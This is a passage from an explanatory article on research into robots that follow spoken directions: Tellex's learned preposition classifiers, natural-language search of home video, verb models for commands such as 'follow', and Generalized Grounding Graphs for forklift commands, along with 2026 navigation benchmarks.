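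These figures are for paths calculated on a computer. The researchers also flew the helicopter along several successful paths and gave it commands during a flight, including "Go up" and "Come back towards the tables and chairs". The helicopter could sense and avoid nearby obstacles, but it needed a map made in advance, with the objects labelled by hand.

Kollar also demonstrated the system on a real robotic wheelchair, five years after Tellex's simulated one. The chair followed directions through double doors, into a lounge, past a spiral staircase and into a kitchen. The demonstration used global inference, so the chair again needed a map of the area. One journey is too few to estimate how often it would have succeeded. The group later worked on a robotic forklift, using a newer model called Generalized Grounding Graphs.

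### Following directions in 2026

Many current systems use large neural networks that choose the robot's movements from the instructions and camera images together, without separate models for verbs, landmarks and prepositions. *X-Nav Technical Report* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists results on R2R-CE, a standard set of simulated indoor routes on which a robot must stop within three metres of its goal. NaVILA, a 2025 system, succeeded on 54% of the routes, and NavGPT-3 succeeded on 81.5% in 2026. Real buildings are still much harder. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two systems on a wheeled robot in ten places. One system's success rate fell from 61% in simulation to 22%. The other system, which chose intermediate points and left the driving to a separate controller,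 fell from 66% to 51%. *NavRSI* (2026) describes a test in which a humanoid robot followed 25 instructions four times each. NavGPT-3 succeeded on 36% of the runs and the paper's new system on 48%. But robots can now manage some long routes without a map. In the X-Nav project, a humanoid followed spoken-style directions for 96.6 metres from an office lobby to a shop in a neighbouring building, waiting 24 seconds on the way for a car and pedestrians to cross.

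## The doctoral thesis: learning prepositions, searching home video and obeying "follow"

In 2006 Tellex defined each spatial word by hand. For her doctoral thesis, she instead had a program learn eleven prepositions from examples. The direction-following system used the learned models, and Tellex also tested the approach on video recorded in a home. With Kollar, she then extended it to commands such as "Follow the person", where the landmark moves.

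### How a program learns "to" and "across"

Each preposition has its own classifier, a program that takes a path and a landmark and estimates the probability that the preposition describes how the path relates to the landmark. Tellex kept the classifiers separate because one path can have several correct descriptions, such as "across the island" and "past the island".

The classifiers use geometric features, which are measurements of the path and the landmark. The features for "to" are the distance from the end of the path to the landmark and the net movement towards the landmark. Suppose one person starts 4 metres from the sink and stops half a metre away, while another moves around beside it, starting 0.2 metres away and finishing 0.1 metres away. The second person ends up closer, but only the first has gone "to the sink". Net movement separates them much better than final distance does,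 at 3.5 metres against 0.1.

Tellex wanted the classifiers to work at any scale, from a snail crossing a leaf to a spaceship crossing the solar system, so the program divides distances by the size of the scene. One measure of size is the diagonal of the smallest box containing both path and landmark. If this is 5 metres for the first person and 2 metres for the second, their net movements become 0.7 and 0.05. Their final distances become 0.1 and 0.05, so judging by final distance alone would still pick the wrong person. On hand-drawn test paths, Tellex found that net movement was the most useful feature for both "to" and "towards".

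Tellex combined the features with naive Bayes, a method that treats each one as a separate piece of evidence:

p(to | features) = p(to) × p(final distance | to) × p(net movement | to) / total

The total is the top line plus the same product for examples that are not "to". Suppose one example in five is a "to", so the odds start at 1 to 4. If a net movement of 0.7 is eight times as common among examples of "to" as among the rest, and a final distance of 0.1 is three times as common, the odds become 1/4 × 8 × 3, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.86.

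The method is called "naive" because it assumes the features are independent within each category. But someone who has walked a long way towards the sink has usually ended up near it, so the model counts some evidence twice, which can make its probabilities too extreme.

In the slides for the thesis defence, also called *Natural Language and Spatial Reasoning*, Tellex compared the full model of "to the sink" with one based only on bounding boxes. The full model gave a good example a probability of 0.99 and a bad one 0.10. The simpler model gave them 0.76 and 0.63, so it barely distinguished them.

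"Across" needs a different set of measurements. A square room has no single main axis for a path to cross, so Tellex's program makes one by drawing a straight line between the path's first and last points and extending it to the edges of the room. The program then measures how much of this axis the person covered, how far apart the ends of the axis are along the walls, and how close the middle of the path is to the middle of the room.

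Suppose someone walks straight through the centre of a room four metres square, starting and stopping half a metre from opposite walls. The path covers 3 metres of a 4-metre axis, whose ends are 8 metres apart along the walls, the greatest distance possible. Someone who cuts a corner, walking between points on adjacent walls that are each a metre from the corner, covers the whole axis. But its ends are only 2 metres apart along the walls, and the middle of the path is more than 2 metres from the centre of the room. The share of the axis covered favours the person who cut the corner, while the other two measurements favour the person who walked through the centre.

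### Five people describe a kitchen

The video came from the Human Speechome Project, a study of how one child learned language. Cameras in the ceilings of the child's home had recorded about 90,000 hours over three years. Software followed the movement in each clip and produced a track, the path of a person across the picture. The researchers manually marked fixed objects such as the sink.

In *Towards Surveillance Video Search by Natural Language Query* (2009), Tellex and Roy first asked annotators whether each clip matched a phrase such as "across the kitchen". The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.65 for "across the kitchen" but only 0.27 for "across the living room". For the living room and dining room together, one annotator accepted 637 clips and the other 209.

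A classifier trained only on kitchen clips agreed with each of these two annotators better than they agreed with each other. Its F-scores against them were 0.58 and 0.59, while their score against each other was 0.47. An F-score combines the share of returned clips that are correct with the share of correct clips that are returned. The classifier returned nearly 400 clips, more than the strict annotator and fewer than the lenient one, so its higher scores don't mean it understood "across" better than people did.

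Tellex and Roy changed the task for their next paper, *Grounding Spatial Prepositions for Video Search* (2009). Five annotators watched clips from two days in the kitchen and completed the sentence "The person is going ..." with one prepositional phrase. One annotator might write "to the counter" and another "across the kitchen" for the same clip. Each annotator saw every clip three times, so a clip could have up to fifteen descriptions. Of 8,415 attempts, annotators left 971 blank and the program could not process another 393, so 7,051 descriptions were usable.

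Tellex and Roy trained the classifiers on 80% of the tracks and tested them on the rest. A clip described as "around the island" counted as a positive example of "around" and a negative example of most other prepositions. This method was quick but imperfect, since a person can go along the island and around it at the same time. They left out some of the most confusing cases, such as "out the door" as a negative example of "to", because the person had often gone to the door as well.

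The classifiers learned useful distinctions, but some may have been specific to that kitchen. Most examples of "around" were "around the island", and Tellex doubted that her model of the word would work well elsewhere. "Through the door" was also difficult because each track came from one camera and stopped at the doorway. An earlier classifier for "along the right side of the island" sometimes returned people on the left side because it did not account for the obstacle in between. Tellex added a feature based on what was visible from where, but it had no clear effect.

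Even an accurate classifier can give poor search results when few clips match. If 10 clips out of 1,000 show someone going to the sink, wrongly accepting 5% of the others adds about 50 irrelevant clips. It was therefore important to test whether the program could put the best matches first.

### Searching with whole sentences

For the open-ended test, fourteen annotators described clips in their own words so that someone else could draw the person's path on a floor plan. The clips lasted 2.5 to 40 seconds and came from cameras all over the main floor. Some of the 696 descriptions were simple, such as "The woman entered the dining room from the living room", while others mentioned particular sides of the table.

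*Grounding Spatial Language for Video Search* (Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, 2010) used the same spatial description clauses (SDCs) for video searches as for directions. The program broke each sentence into clauses and scored a track against all of them. It treated every clause as a description of the entire track, a crude approximation when a person first crossed the kitchen and then went down the hall.

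Tellex tested the search by having the program rank ten clips for each description, made up of the one the annotator had watched and nine chosen at random. The original clip came first or second for 58.3% of the descriptions. When the program used only the landmarks, the figure fell to 39.9%; random ranking would have achieved 20%. Landmarks alone were useful partly because they could rule out clips from other rooms. Adding the prepositions helped more here than in the direction-following test with a complete map, where they had made little difference.

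The test was unfair to the program on "down". Annotators almost always used the word in "down the hallway", and people in the hallway rarely did anything but walk down it, so the nine random clips could include other people walking down the hallway. Ranking one of these clips above the original counted against the program, even though the clip matched the description.

Tellex also ran seven searches on a set of fifty clips and marked the relevant clips herself. She scored the results by average precision. Each time a relevant clip appears in the ranking, this measure takes the share of clips so far that are relevant, then averages those shares. If the only two relevant clips come first and third, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83.

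The mean for the seven searches was 0.858. "People walking down the hall" scored 0.967, which confirms that "down" was not the problem in the other test. The lowest score, 0.583, was for people walking "from the hallway door, around the island, to the kitchen sink". The test was small. Tellex chose and judged the seven searches herself, and fifty clips are very few compared with 90,000 hours of recordings. In 2026, a product page for Knogin's *Surveillance Natural-Language Frame Search* advertises searches of recorded camera footage for descriptions such as "person in a red jacket near gate 3", although the product returns individual frames, not tracks of movement.

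### Following someone who might turn round

For commands such as "Follow the person to the kitchen", Kollar and colleagues gave the robot verb models that compare its path with the person's.

For every second of movement, the program answers six yes-or-no questions: is the robot moving, is the person moving, is the robot moving towards the person, is the person moving towards the robot, are they close together, and can one see the other? It also checks combinations of these, then calculates the fraction of the time each was true. If a robot moves towards a person for nine seconds out of ten and the person never moves towards it, the two measurements are 0.9 and 0, which looks more like "follow" than "meet". A naive Bayes classifier combines the measurements, as it does for prepositions. In the thesis, Tellex also used the distance between the robot and the person at the start and end, which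 helps with "meet" because they should start far apart and finish close together.

To choose an action, the program searches several hundred possible paths for the robot and the person, picks the pair that best fits the command and takes the first step. It then plans again from the new positions. With the verb models, each plan took about five seconds to compute.

To follow a command with several parts, the program has to tell when each part is finished. Given "Go to the restroom and then follow the person", it starts with only the first clause. Once the robot has reached the restroom, any further movement makes its path a worse example of going there. When the scores of the best plans keep getting worse, the program adds the second clause.

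The researchers tested 46 commands in a simulator, using a map with objects labelled by hand. The robot obeyed 90% of those with "go", 80% with "follow", 78% with "avoid", 70% with "meet" and 29% with "bring". There were only about ten commands for each verb, so one more success or failure would have changed a score by ten percentage points or more, but "bring" still scored far below the others.

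"Bring" takes longer than the other actions, and the program often could not search far enough ahead to find a complete plan. The robot has to collect someone before taking them to the destination, so its next move depends on whether it has already collected them. Measurements averaged over the whole path largely lose this order. Kollar and colleagues suggested that one bit of memory, recording whether the robot had collected the person, might solve the problem. They did not know how a robot could work out from the command that it needed this memory.

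The system also obeyed six of ten commands that combined verbs, and six of ten commands when a program had detected the objects. In all these tests, the simulated person followed a path recorded in advance, so the tests did not show how the robot would perform with someone who reacted to it.

### Sentences that SDCs could not represent

When Tellex labelled the written directions, she found several kinds of sentence that did not fit the four slots of an SDC. "Follow the atrium all the way to the right" gives the verb two arguments, "the atrium" and "all the way to the right", but an SDC has only one landmark slot. "Do not go through the glass and wooden doors" requires a way to represent "not", and "You must turn right or left" requires one for "or". An SDC also had no place for "in order" in an instruction to pass three numbered classrooms in order.

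"Go down the hall to the right of the whiteboard" can mean that the hall is to the right of the whiteboard or that the reader should go to the right of the whiteboard. An SDC can represent either meaning, but it cannot record that both are possible. Because the program used a flat sequence of clauses, it also treated the landmark in "the door across from the elevators" as a collection of words and could not tell whether to approach the door or the elevators.

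Tellex also wanted robots to understand goals. She asked an annotator to complete "The person is ..." instead of "The person is going ...", and got answers such as "preparing food" and "tidying up". A request such as "Get me a soda" specifies a result, and the robot has to work out the movements. Tellex expected this to require a much larger search over possible actions, and search size had already been one of her main practical problems.

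### Keeping the structure of a command

In February 2011, *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Manipulation*, by Kollar, Dickerson and colleagues, described a version that kept clauses nested inside one another. A simulated forklift could use it to carry out "Go to the pallet next to the trailer". But each word's model still needed its own set of examples, which were hard to obtain for verbs such as "pick up".

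Later that year, Tellex, Kollar and colleagues introduced the full successor, Generalized Grounding Graphs, in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*. For each command, the program builds a network whose connections follow the grammar of the sentence. In "Put the pallet on the truck", it connects "on the truck" to "put", because the truck is where the pallet should end up. In "Go to the pallet on the truck", it connects the same words to "the pallet", because they identify which pallet the speaker means.

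The program then looks for the objects, places and actions that best fit all the parts together. For "Put the pallet on the truck", it multiplies four probabilities:

p(match) = p(put) × p(the pallet) × p(on) × p(the truck)

Here p(on) is the probability that "on" correctly describes the relation between a possible destination and a possible truck. It depends on their positions and not on the word "truck", so the program can apply what it has learned about "on" to other landmarks. p(put) depends on the robot's action and the two arguments the verb needs, the pallet and the destination.

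The program could also learn the meanings from whole commands. Forty-five people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, watched 22 videos of a simulated forklift and wrote commands that would have produced the actions. The researchers marked which objects and places the phrases referred to. The program then learned how much weight to give each combination of a word and a geometric feature, such as the word "on" with a landmark that supported the object.

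To test the system, the researchers ran its plans in a simulator and asked five people whether each resulting video showed the forklift obeying the command. They also showed people the original videos and random ones.

| Video shown with the command | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| Original video | 91% |
| Random video | 11% |
| System's plan, 30 most confident commands, clauses marked by hand | 63% |
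| System's plan, 30 most confident commands, clauses found automatically | 54% |
| System's plan, all test commands, clauses marked by hand | 47% |
| Plan chosen with random scores | 28% |

The system did much better than random scoring, which reached 28% because the search considered only a limited range of plausible actions. It also did better on the commands it was most confident about, so it could have used its confidence to decide when to ask for help. But the 54% for fully automatic processing covers only those 30 commands, and the researchers did not report a score for the full set of commands. They also split longer commands into single clauses for this test.

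Nesting solved the problem of verbs with two arguments, but the system still could not handle negation, conditions such as "if a truck comes in", or words such as "all". It also could not yet connect the pronoun "it" with the object mentioned earlier. It depended on detailed labels and handled rare words poorly. One person, for example, called a pallet that stood apart from the others "the lonely pallet", but "lonely" had not appeared in the training data.

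The learned meanings also depended on the training examples. In *Approaching the Symbol Grounding Problem with Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2011), Tellex, Kollar and colleagues trained separate models on hand-drawn paths, written directions and forklift commands. Accuracy for "to" was 99% on hand-drawn paths, 71% on directions and 79% on forklift commands. The model trained on directions tended to go past the landmark, probably because people often wrote things like "walk to the end of the hall and turn left".

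Actions also varied greatly in scale. "Unload the truck" requires a long series of movements. At the other extreme, one annotator posted detailed instructions for picking up a dime with a forklift by tilting the forks and reversing gently until the coin flipped onto one of them. If the robot had planned with actions small enough for the dime, its search for a way to unload a truck would have been extremely long. The researchers were working on a hierarchy of large and small actions to address this.
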